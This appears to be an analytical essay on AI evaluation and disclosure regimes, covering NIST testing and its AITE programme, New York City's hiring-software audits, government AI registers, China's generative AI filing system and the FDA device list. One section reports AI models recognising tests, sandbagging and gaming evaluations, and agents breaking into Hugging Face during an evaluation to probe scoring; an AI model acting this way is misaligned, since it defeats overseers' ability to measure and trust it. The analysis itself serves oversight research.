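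Accuracy on these tests has improved greatly. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's 2018 report for NIST found that the best software missed the matching photograph in 0.2 percent of searches of a large database, down from 4 percent in 2014. Developers could not have achieved this by memorising the test photographs. But this does not show that publishing results made developers work harder. The report attributes the improvement mainly to a new technology, deep neural networks, which would have spread through the industry with or without a ranking. There is also no good comparison group, because so many developers took part.

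NIST test results matter for sales. Companies regularly announce a first place in a NIST test, and some public agencies ask bidders for their NIST results. NIST reports many measures for several kinds of photograph, so a company can advertise only the table in which it came first. The full results are public, and an expert buyer can look up the rest.

A good overall result can also hide higher error rates for particular groups. In 2019 NIST reported that many face recognition algorithms falsely matched different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others, while some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. A police force that chose software by overall accuracy alone could miss these differences. Amazon did not submit its product for the study, which was voluntary, and said its cloud service was unsuited to NIST's method of testing.

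NIST's results also apply only to the software it received, which may be a prototype rather than the product on sale. The same problem arose with Llama 4, but the buyer of a face recognition system can require the tested version in the contract.

### Test data that developers never see

In July 2026 NIST extended this approach to other kinds of AI with its voluntary AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. Outside organisations provide tasks and datasets that nobody else can access, and developers submit models. NIST (2026) says in its road map that it will publish a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and the uncertainty in those scores.

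Public tests lose value once their questions and answers are online, because developers may train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them with other internet data. A model can then score well on those questions without being able to answer similar new ones. Keeping the data secret prevents this and lets NIST use material that is too sensitive to publish.

The first three tests are quite narrow. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes 641 trials on images for controlling quantum dots (tiny structures used in electronics and quantum computing), 10,000 on images of genetic variation, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. The larger tests can detect fairly small differences. If a model got 5 percent of the 10,000 genetic trials wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points.

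Secret data cannot prevent every kind of gaming. A developer could train a model heavily on similar images, which might help only on NIST's test. Repeated submissions would also give the developer some information about the hidden data, because each score shows whether the last change helped. A company that supplied a dataset and had an interest in a submitted model would have an even larger advantage. The road map invites participants to either supply datasets or submit models but does not explain how NIST would check for links between the two groups.

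Publishing every result would prevent the selective reporting that Chatbot Arena allowed. The overview promises to post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations behind them. The road map promises results for each "eligible" model, so which results are published could depend on how NIST defines that word.

AITE's initial tests measure how well models analyse images, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the platform as focused on model safety. A model could analyse images well and still give dangerous advice. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and add that a published result is not an endorsement. Developers may well leave both warnings out of their advertisements.

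It is too early to say how developers will respond. At launch, AITE had results from a single example model, and the evaluation period was due to begin in August 2026. AITE's first phase will accept very few additional models and tests. Developers of the most advanced models may hesitate to submit them for a public comparison they could lose, although NIST says it will protect submitted models as controlled information.

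Much official testing of the most advanced models produces no public ranking. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a renegotiated agreement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre is also helping the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI tools before other agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that a spokesman for the purchasing agency did not answer when asked whether it would publish the assessments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework for advanced models. Unpublished results can still influence developers through the officials who see them, but other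 buyers cannot act on them.

Buyers may rely on whatever scores are public. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that organisations increasingly use automated tests to support decisions about buying AI, particularly when they are short of time or money. NIST cautions in its draft guidance that such tests suit stable tasks with verifiable answers better than subjective tasks or work that an AI does with people.

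### Models that recognise a test

In all these cases the developer might have gamed the test, but capable AI models can also detect a test and behave differently during it. The closest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

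Models may also try to find out what earns a good score. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that the incident had renewed scrutiny of how evaluators test AI.

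As a result, buyers can infer less from a listing. The assessor in the earlier examples passes 95 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones, so if half of all systems are safe, a system that passes has an 83 percent chance of being safe. If half of the unsafe systems detect the test and behave well enough to pass every time, the assessor passes 60 percent of unsafe systems, and the chance that a listed system is safe falls to 61 percent.

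Safeguards against dishonest developers would not fully solve this problem, because even a fully cooperative developer could receive a listing its model does not deserve. Secret questions stop a model from memorising the answers, but it may still detect that it is being tested. A second assessor adds little if the model detects both tests, and publishing every attempt does not help if they are all misleading in the same way.

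How much it matters that a model can detect testing depends on what a listing certifies. Face recognition software cannot match photographs more accurately by detecting that NIST is testing it, so a high score there is still good evidence of ability. A low score from a more general model is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, because the model might have deliberately underperformed. Listings for conduct, such as refusing dangerous requests or staying within set limits, are the most affected, since a model could behave well only when it detects signs of being checked. A registry that certifies conduct would need evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests.

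## Compliance with public AI registers and posted audits

A law requiring organisations to publish information about their own AI systems relies on their compliance, unlike an outside audit such as *Gender Shades*. Several research teams have counted how many organisations comply. They have looked mainly at the audits of hiring software that New York City employers must post on their websites, and at the registers in which governments list the AI they use. New York's system is not strictly a registry, because the city keeps no central list of the audits.

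### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

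The audit compares how often the tool favours each group. If software advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it could still be sued under a different law.

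Few employers posted anything at first. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) reported that an early search had found audit results from only five companies. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The count doesn't establish that the roughly 95 percent of employers for which the students found no audit broke the law. An employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its use, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have seen the results and chosen not to publish them. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that someone who finds no audit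 cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

The study can't determine the compliance rate because nobody has a reliable figure for how many employers use software that the law covers. If only the 18 employers with audits used it, the rate was 100 percent. If a fifth of the 391 employers did, the rate was 23 percent, and if three fifths did, it was less than 8 percent.

### Who decides whether the law applies

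Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the city's definition gives them broad discretion. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 60 percent of its decision on a software score and 40 percent on an interview needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights probably doesn't, even if it uses identical software and rejects the same people, and outsiders have no way to check the weights.

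This makes it cheap to avoid the duty to publish. A company doesn't have to falsify an audit or change its software if it can describe its hiring process differently. (The EU's AI Act also lets some providers assess themselves as exempt.)

The definition became narrower while the city was writing its rules. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. It covers only software that determines for itself how much weight to give each piece of information, so a tool with weights set by hand would fall outside it, even if they were deliberately discriminatory. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the city's draft rules, so they weren't neutral observers. But their account fits the low number of audits, and it is a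 plausible case of regulatory capture through the wording of a rule.

The same interviews help explain why even a willing employer may struggle to comply. Most employers lease their hiring software, and the law places duties on them but not on vendors, because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. Auditors therefore often need data from vendors that have no duty to provide it. The auditors also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, which is a problem because the law requires an independent auditor.

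Employers also have a financial reason not to post audits, which could give plaintiffs useful evidence. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. In December 2025, New York State expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even without intent to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that this makes using a tool riskier when data show it has such effects, although using one without an audit is also risky. An employer with a poor audit result may reasonably choose to risk a fine rather than publish it.

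### What the posted audits contain

The published results look good. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, found that the 18 reports in the student survey amounted to 13 different ones, and that 96 percent of the impact ratios in them were above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that even-handed, or employers with bad results may have kept them private, as models of selective disclosure predict. Without the unpublished audits, researchers can't tell how much of the favorable pattern is due to selection.

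Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for audits. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies violated it.

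The posted audits are often weak evidence about bias, partly because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 45 advance. The impact ratio is 0.9, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But another 50 men and 50 women did not state their sex, and 30 of those men and 15 of those women advanced. When they are included, 80 of 150 men and 60 of 150 women advanced, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could fail the four-fifths rule once they allowed for applicants with missing data.

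The prescribed measures also don't always match how employers use the tools. If half the men and half the women score above the median, a scoring tool gets a perfect ratio of 1. But an employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers might still interview ten men. Some audits used "test data" instead of records of the employer's real applicants, or combined data in ways that readers couldn't separate. Early news reports nevertheless said the law required companies to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias.

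Posted audits can also disappear. Some employers and auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out of their data. A central archive of dated copies would preserve old audits and let researchers see whether a tool's results improve from year to year. They can't reliably do that now, which makes it hard to know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

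### The city finds one problem and the state finds 17

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also said that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, and had received no new resources to fill the gap when the law passed. The department favoured an "education-first approach" to employers.

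In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. Auditors had placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, which misrouted 75 percent of them. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that offers bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Job applicants also rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain about it.

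The city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and how the company posted its results. One company can account for several violations, so the count doesn't show how many of the 32 broke the law. All 32 had already published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that had posted nothing. The city took the names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so these were some of the most visible employers.

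The city had to rely on outside researchers for names, which is a good argument for a central register. But a register wouldn't have been enough, because the city missed most of the problems in audits it already had. According to the Comptroller, city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the relevant expertise.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.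 These refusals matter because a regulator that waits for complaints will seldom discover employers that disclose nothing. Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

The department changed considerably in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies declared that nobody can escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 as one of the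 laws the department enforces, but the large case it describes, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay. The department now has the staff to examine hiring audits properly, but it is still unclear whether it will.

### Registers of the AI that governments use

The Comptroller also examined how the city tracks its own AI and criticised the city for relying on agencies to report what they use, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is some progress, but the count doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

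In an OECD survey of 36 countries, 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only three required agencies to report their uses to a central list, and ten others had voluntary lists (Das and Guha, 2026, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*).

The United Kingdom is one of the countries with a mandatory list. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) began as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and became compulsory for central government departments and some other public bodies in February 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. Each record has a short general description (Tier 1) and a more detailed account of how the tool works, its purpose and its possible effects (Tier 2). The government published only Tier 1 during the pilot but now publishes both.

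No regulator reviews a British department's record before publication, and a department that fails to register a tool can still use it and faces no penalty. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) contrasts this with China's filing system, in which the regulator can keep a service off the market. British departments also decide when a change to a tool is large enough to require updating its record. In 2022, two police forces published a record of a tool, then not yet in use, for grading the risk of future domestic abuse. The public depends on the forces to update that record if the tool's status or design changes.

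The register had fewer than ten entries in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025, and Das and Guha counted 133 in the summer of 2026. Most of the growth came after registration became compulsory, which suggests that a central government instruction has some effect even without a penalty. Departments were probably also using more AI, so the rule may not explain all of the growth. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the small number of published records. The total also gives equal weight to entries of very different importance, such as the domestic abuse tool and a chatbot that answers civil servants' questions about personnel matters.

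The Dutch register is much larger, although registration has been voluntary. The number of descriptions in the Algorithm Register rose 40 percent, from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. The number of participating organisations grew by only 9 percent, from 471 to 513, so most of the new entries probably came from organisations that had already joined. An earlier study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

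A long register can therefore contain entries with little information. In late 2024, for instance, the Algorithm Register included a tool that analyses data to decide whether a place needs camera surveillance. The entry classed the tool as "impactful", but its "impact assessment" field contained only the words "Field not filled in."

Germany has no federal register designed for the public. Its nearest equivalent is the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), a voluntary platform that started in January 2025 with 46 systems in use and had 115 by May 2026. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) compared the platform with a checklist from a proposal for a national register. The platform has a field for data protection impact assessments, but it was blank for every system they analysed, with no public explanation. They conclude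 that the platform mainly helps officials learn from one another. Their overall scores need some care because every checklist item has equal weight, so a missing logo lowers the score as much as missing information about fundamental rights.

### Missing fields, blank fields and missing systems

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from national and international lists covering 72 countries. They grouped the information into 23 fields so that they could compare lists that use different wording. Every list gave the system's name and the organisation responsible, and most gave a description and the type of technology. Only the US inventory had a field for how someone can appeal. Only the Dutch and US lists had one for risks, only the French and Dutch for the legal basis, and only the French and US for outside evaluation. So the fields these lists most often lack are those an affected person would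 need to challenge a decision.

These results depend somewhat on how the researchers grouped the fields. For example, Das and Guha don't count the British list as having a field for risks, but Pi and colleagues report that British records include impact assessments and measures to reduce risk.

An answer, for example about appeals, can be absent because the register has no field for it or because the agency left the field blank. The government has to change the form to fix the first problem, while the second requires someone to follow up with the agency. A blank field is also more informative to readers than a missing one, because it shows that the agency had the chance to answer.

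Simple completion rates can mislead because they don't account for how many fields a register has. A government could raise its rate by removing the questions that are hard to answer. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, and on average 55 percent of them were filled in. Argentina's register had five fields and Singapore's had eight, and both were 100 percent complete. A typical US record therefore had about 11 or 12 answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine one.

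Das and Guha also checked whether different lists for the same country contained the same systems. They compared several national lists with Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection that covers much of Europe.

| Country | Records in the national list | Records in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
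| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |

The two British lists are almost the same length but have only six confirmed systems in common, so someone who consulted just one would miss nearly everything in the other. The lists have different rules about what to include, so the small overlap doesn't prove that either is wrong. One may also describe a whole project where the other describes a single tool, and researchers can miss a match when names or languages differ.

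As with New York's hiring tools, nobody knows how many systems there are to register, so the share that the registers contain can't be calculated. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Here that method gives a total of about 3,000 systems for Britain (133 × 135 ÷ 6) and about 240 for Norway. Neither figure is reliable, because the method assumes that each list is a random sample of the same systems, and agencies don't choose what to disclose at random. Every match that the researchers missed also makes the estimate too high.

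### Why more entries need not mean more safety

If a ministry's register entries rise from 10 to 20 in a year, it may have adopted ten new tools, disclosed ten old ones, or split ten large projects into twenty entries. Disclosing old tools improves openness, but none of these changes shows that any tool became safer. A safety advocate would want the ministry to withdraw a tool that wrongly refuses benefits, but doing so would shorten a register of tools in use.

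Many entries also describe systems that aren't in use. Among the records in Das and Guha's study that gave a stage of development, only about half were for operational systems, and the share varied greatly by country. In the Netherlands 91 percent were operational, while in Colombia about two thirds were still in development. A ranking of countries by number of entries would count systems in development the same as systems in use.

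A register entry does not normally mean that anyone has found the system lawful. The stated purpose of the Dutch Algorithm Register is to make algorithms easier to find and understand, while the Dutch Data Protection Authority coordinates checks on whether they comply with the rules.

Researchers would need to connect a register's entries to records of harm to learn about safety from it, and those records are mostly missing for AI. But an agency that decides benefit claims should already know how many people appealed and how many of its decisions it has had to reverse. The US inventory is the only one that has a field about appeals, and even there the field is often blank.

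### Box-ticking and what it may achieve

Some critics think registers do harm by making governments look more accountable than they are. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen described the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki as a possible form of "ethics theater". Peljto and colleagues summarise their argument as being that the two cities listed mostly uncontroversial tools and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. If registers usually do this, the public mainly sees the systems it has least reason to worry about.

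Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, tested this criticism in the Netherlands by analysing 33 policy documents and interviewing 27 people, both officials who fill in the register and members of oversight authorities and watchdog groups who might use it. Her findings support much of the criticism, since public bodies disclosed information selectively and the oversight authorities and watchdog groups didn't find the entries useful.

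But Nieuwenhuizen also found that the register may benefit the organisations themselves, because officials completing an entry have to ask whether a tool is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Some may never have asked these questions. She therefore calls the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues report that another team reached similar conclusions in case studies of six Dutch public organisations.

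For example, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, the ACM, had listed 15 algorithms by February 2026. An ACM specialist said in Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026) that registration had made staff decide what counts as an algorithm and prompted them to update and expand their internal list. This is believable, since an organisation can't check tools it doesn't know it has, but the account comes from the ACM itself, on a government website that encourages other agencies to register. The ACM also describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms, so that companies can't use the details to evade its investigations.

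The argument for internal benefits is weaker when an agency treats the form as a chore. An official can copy a standard sentence about risk without thinking about it, and a reader may not be able to tell. Outside scrutiny would make this harder to get away with, so the internal benefit probably depends partly on readers who ask questions. There is some such scrutiny in the UK, where Pi and colleagues report that civil society groups have used the register to investigate how government uses algorithms.

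The evidence for internal benefits comes mainly from officials describing their own work. A stronger study would follow agencies from before they registered their tools until a year or two afterwards, and count the tools they corrected, restricted or withdrew. Agencies that joined later could serve as a comparison. The Dutch register would suit this because several hundred organisations have joined it at different times, but researchers would need access to internal records as well as the published entries.

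## Registries tied to market access in China, the United States and the European Union

A Chinese company that offers the public an unfiled chatbot can lose the product, whereas a Dutch agency can keep using an algorithm it leaves off the national register. The United States and the European Union also tie public lists of AI systems to permission to sell, but less directly. The American list records decisions the regulator has already made, and most entries in the European database will be companies' own statements.

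### From self-assessment to filing number

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The rules don't define those capabilities. In practice, the duty covers every public-facing AI service, including foreign ones, according to Pi and colleagues. It doesn't normally cover tools that a company offers only to its own staff, according to the lawyers 朱 and 吕 in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026).

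The full procedure has four steps, according to Pi and colleagues and Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign companies through the process:

1. The provider assesses its own service and writes a security report. It attaches documents such as its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
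2. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reviews the documents and tries out the service. It may ask for changes and then test again.
3. The CAC conducts a second review at national level.
4. The CAC publishes an entry with a filing number, and the provider must display the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page.

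China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical pass marks for the self-assessment in guidance issued in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. Under the guidance, a provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. The assessor draws at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

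A service could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and pass. The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible because it stops a model from passing by refusing everything. But a provider that writes its own test questions can also train the model on them. Provincial officials can ask their own questions, which should limit this. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials check submissions, and doubt that they can fully verify so much technical detail.

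The provincial stage is also rather informal. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for its meetings and repeated tests, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing. The wait is usually two to five months (Qian, *China's AI Landscape*). Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average there to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Officials who coach applicants and want their city to have many filings may find it harder to reject an application. The loose procedures could also give the authorities leverage over companies waiting for a filing number, including foreign ones such as Apple.

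### The lighter route for applications

A company that builds a product on a model that another company has already filed can usually follow a lighter procedure, called registration. The local internet regulator handles registration and issues an "online launch number". Sabio explains that officials look mainly at what the application does, how it handles data and how it filters the model's output, because the model's filing has already covered its training. A company generally needs a full filing if it trains its own model, hosts an open-source model itself for public use, or changes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

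The boundary between the two routes is unclear because, as 朱 and 吕 point out, no published rule specifies how much fine-tuning, or additional training, turns an application into a new model. A developer that wants to avoid the longer review has a reason to describe its product as a simple connection to a filed model. Sabio lists this description as a common mistake by companies that had fine-tuned the model or were running it themselves. Some of these companies may have misunderstood the rule.

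Other companies don't register at all because they believe the underlying model's filing covers them. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that added a filed model's question-answering to its own product. Local inspectors decided the product was a public service in its own right, so the company had to register.

### Why the Chinese counts are rising

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misconduct in AI applications. Missing filings and registrations were among the main targets of the first phase. Officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in that phase, according to 朱 and 吕. The total covers all kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many products were unfiled.

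Between the end of 2025 and 31 October 2026, registrations rose from 435 to 955 and filings from 748 to 1,245. The earlier figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the later ones are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Figures for dates in between are in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), 朱 and 吕, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026).

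| Months of 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

New registrations in September and October were nearly five times those in January and February, while new filings grew less than threefold. This would be expected if the campaign frightened companies that had relied on another company's filing into registering. The timing also fits, since Sabio advises companies to allow several weeks to several months for registration. But companies were probably also launching more applications, since ABC Color reports that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June. The counts don't show how much each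 cause contributed. It would help to know how many of the newly registered products were already on sale before April.

Local governments also pay developers for registry entries. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and that dozens of cities offer one-off payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing.

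Filed models can also have an advantage with customers. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area subsidises companies that use AI models, but applicants must prove that the CAC has the model on file, which gives buyers a reason to choose filed models.

A payment for each filing rewards companies whether or not anyone uses their products. For example, a company that spent 300,000 yuan on lightly modifying an open-source model and completing the filing procedure would gain 700,000 yuan from a 1 million yuan reward, even with no customers. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 971 records in April 2025 with "large model" in their names and suggests that most were lightly tuned copies of well-known models. Qian suspects that some companies file because of the subsidies. Neither source establishes how many, and a modified model may still be useful.

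The officials who pay these rewards also have an interest in the total. The Beijing Municipal Government advertises in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city has 30 percent of the country's filed models. Such rankings are poor evidence of technical strength. In Trivium China's data, Alibaba had 66 records and DeepSeek had three, although DeepSeek's models had just surprised the world. Trivium China's total of 3,739 records combines two official lists that partly overlap, which is why it is much larger than the CAC's count of filed services for the same period.

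### What a Chinese entry leaves out

The CAC collects a lot of information about each system but publishes very little of it. Public records give basic facts such as the service's name, the company behind it, the filing number and sometimes a short description. Pi and colleagues found no searchable website, only batches of records that readers had to download as Word documents and combine themselves. The CAC does not publish the security report or test results, so a customer can check that a service passed but not whether 91 or 99 percent of its answers were acceptable.

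Developers seldom publish safety test results voluntarily. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. According to the same report, Chinese rules have mainly covered online services inside the country, so a company that releases a model's weights on an international platform can reach users the filing system was not designed to protect.

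The public list's main weakness is that it records few updates. Providers must report changes to the information they filed within ten working days, according to Pi and colleagues. Qian found that few developers had filed updates separately and that an entry normally covers a whole family of models. DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1, for example, share one entry. The CAC's notice for September and October records a change to only one of more than 1,100 entries, although Chinese developers release new versions far more often than that. Developers may be reporting these versions to the regulator privately, but customers cannot know whether officials tested the version on sale.

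In 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect filed and registered AI services, and it published the findings on 6 December. More than 60 percent of the companies had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data, and over 200 services had no proof that they had met China's basic cybersecurity requirements, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reports that one leading developer left the qualifications and training of its outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers, without oversight. The bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety.

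The bureau also observed that most operators concentrate on making their models give fewer wrong answers and have much weaker control over data. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts something like this when a reward depends on the tasks that are easiest to measure. The self-assessment sets percentages for acceptable answers, while the honesty of a company's data records is harder to score. But Chinese companies would worry about forbidden answers even without a registry, because those answers can bring separate penalties. Without inspections from before 2023, nobody can tell how much the filing system shifted companies' attention.

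The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret. The bureau did not explain how the police chose companies, and it gave no comparable figure for companies that had never filed, so filed services might still be safer than unfiled ones. The figure doesn't separate missing paperwork from problems that could have hurt somebody. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, the bureau complained that many companies still think the underlying model's filing covers them, more than two years after the system began, so the campaign that started in April had evidently not persuaded everyone.

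### What a place on the FDA's list means

The FDA lists an AI-enabled medical device only after authorising it. Most of these devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer names a similar device already on the market, the "predicate", and argues that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness.

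For software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, for example, the manufacturer would typically run it on stored scans, compare the results with specialists' readings, and show that it performs about as well as the predicate. The manufacturer would not normally have to show that patients recover better in hospitals that use the software. A new kind of device with no predicate can go through a procedure called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence. Few AI devices have gone through premarket approval.

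Small differences can add up when each device relies on an earlier one. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, traced devices back through their predicates and found that more than a third of those studied descended from devices that used no AI. Calling a device "equivalent" is less informative when the original was a simple tool for viewing images, though that doesn't make the newer device unsafe.

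The FDA first published its list of AI-enabled medical devices in September 2021, with 343 devices. By mid-2025 the list had more than 1,200, about three quarters of them in radiology. Each entry gives the device's name, manufacturer, medical field and date of authorisation, and a submission number that readers can use to find a public summary of the evidence.

Those summaries often give little detail. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 devices and found that 126 had been through only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. For 59 devices, the summary didn't give the number of patients or images in the study. Only 17 summaries reported that the manufacturer had considered how the device performed in different demographic groups. The researchers also trained software on X-rays from one hospital to detect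 collapsed lungs, and it did markedly worse on X-rays from other hospitals, a weakness that a test at a single hospital can easily miss.

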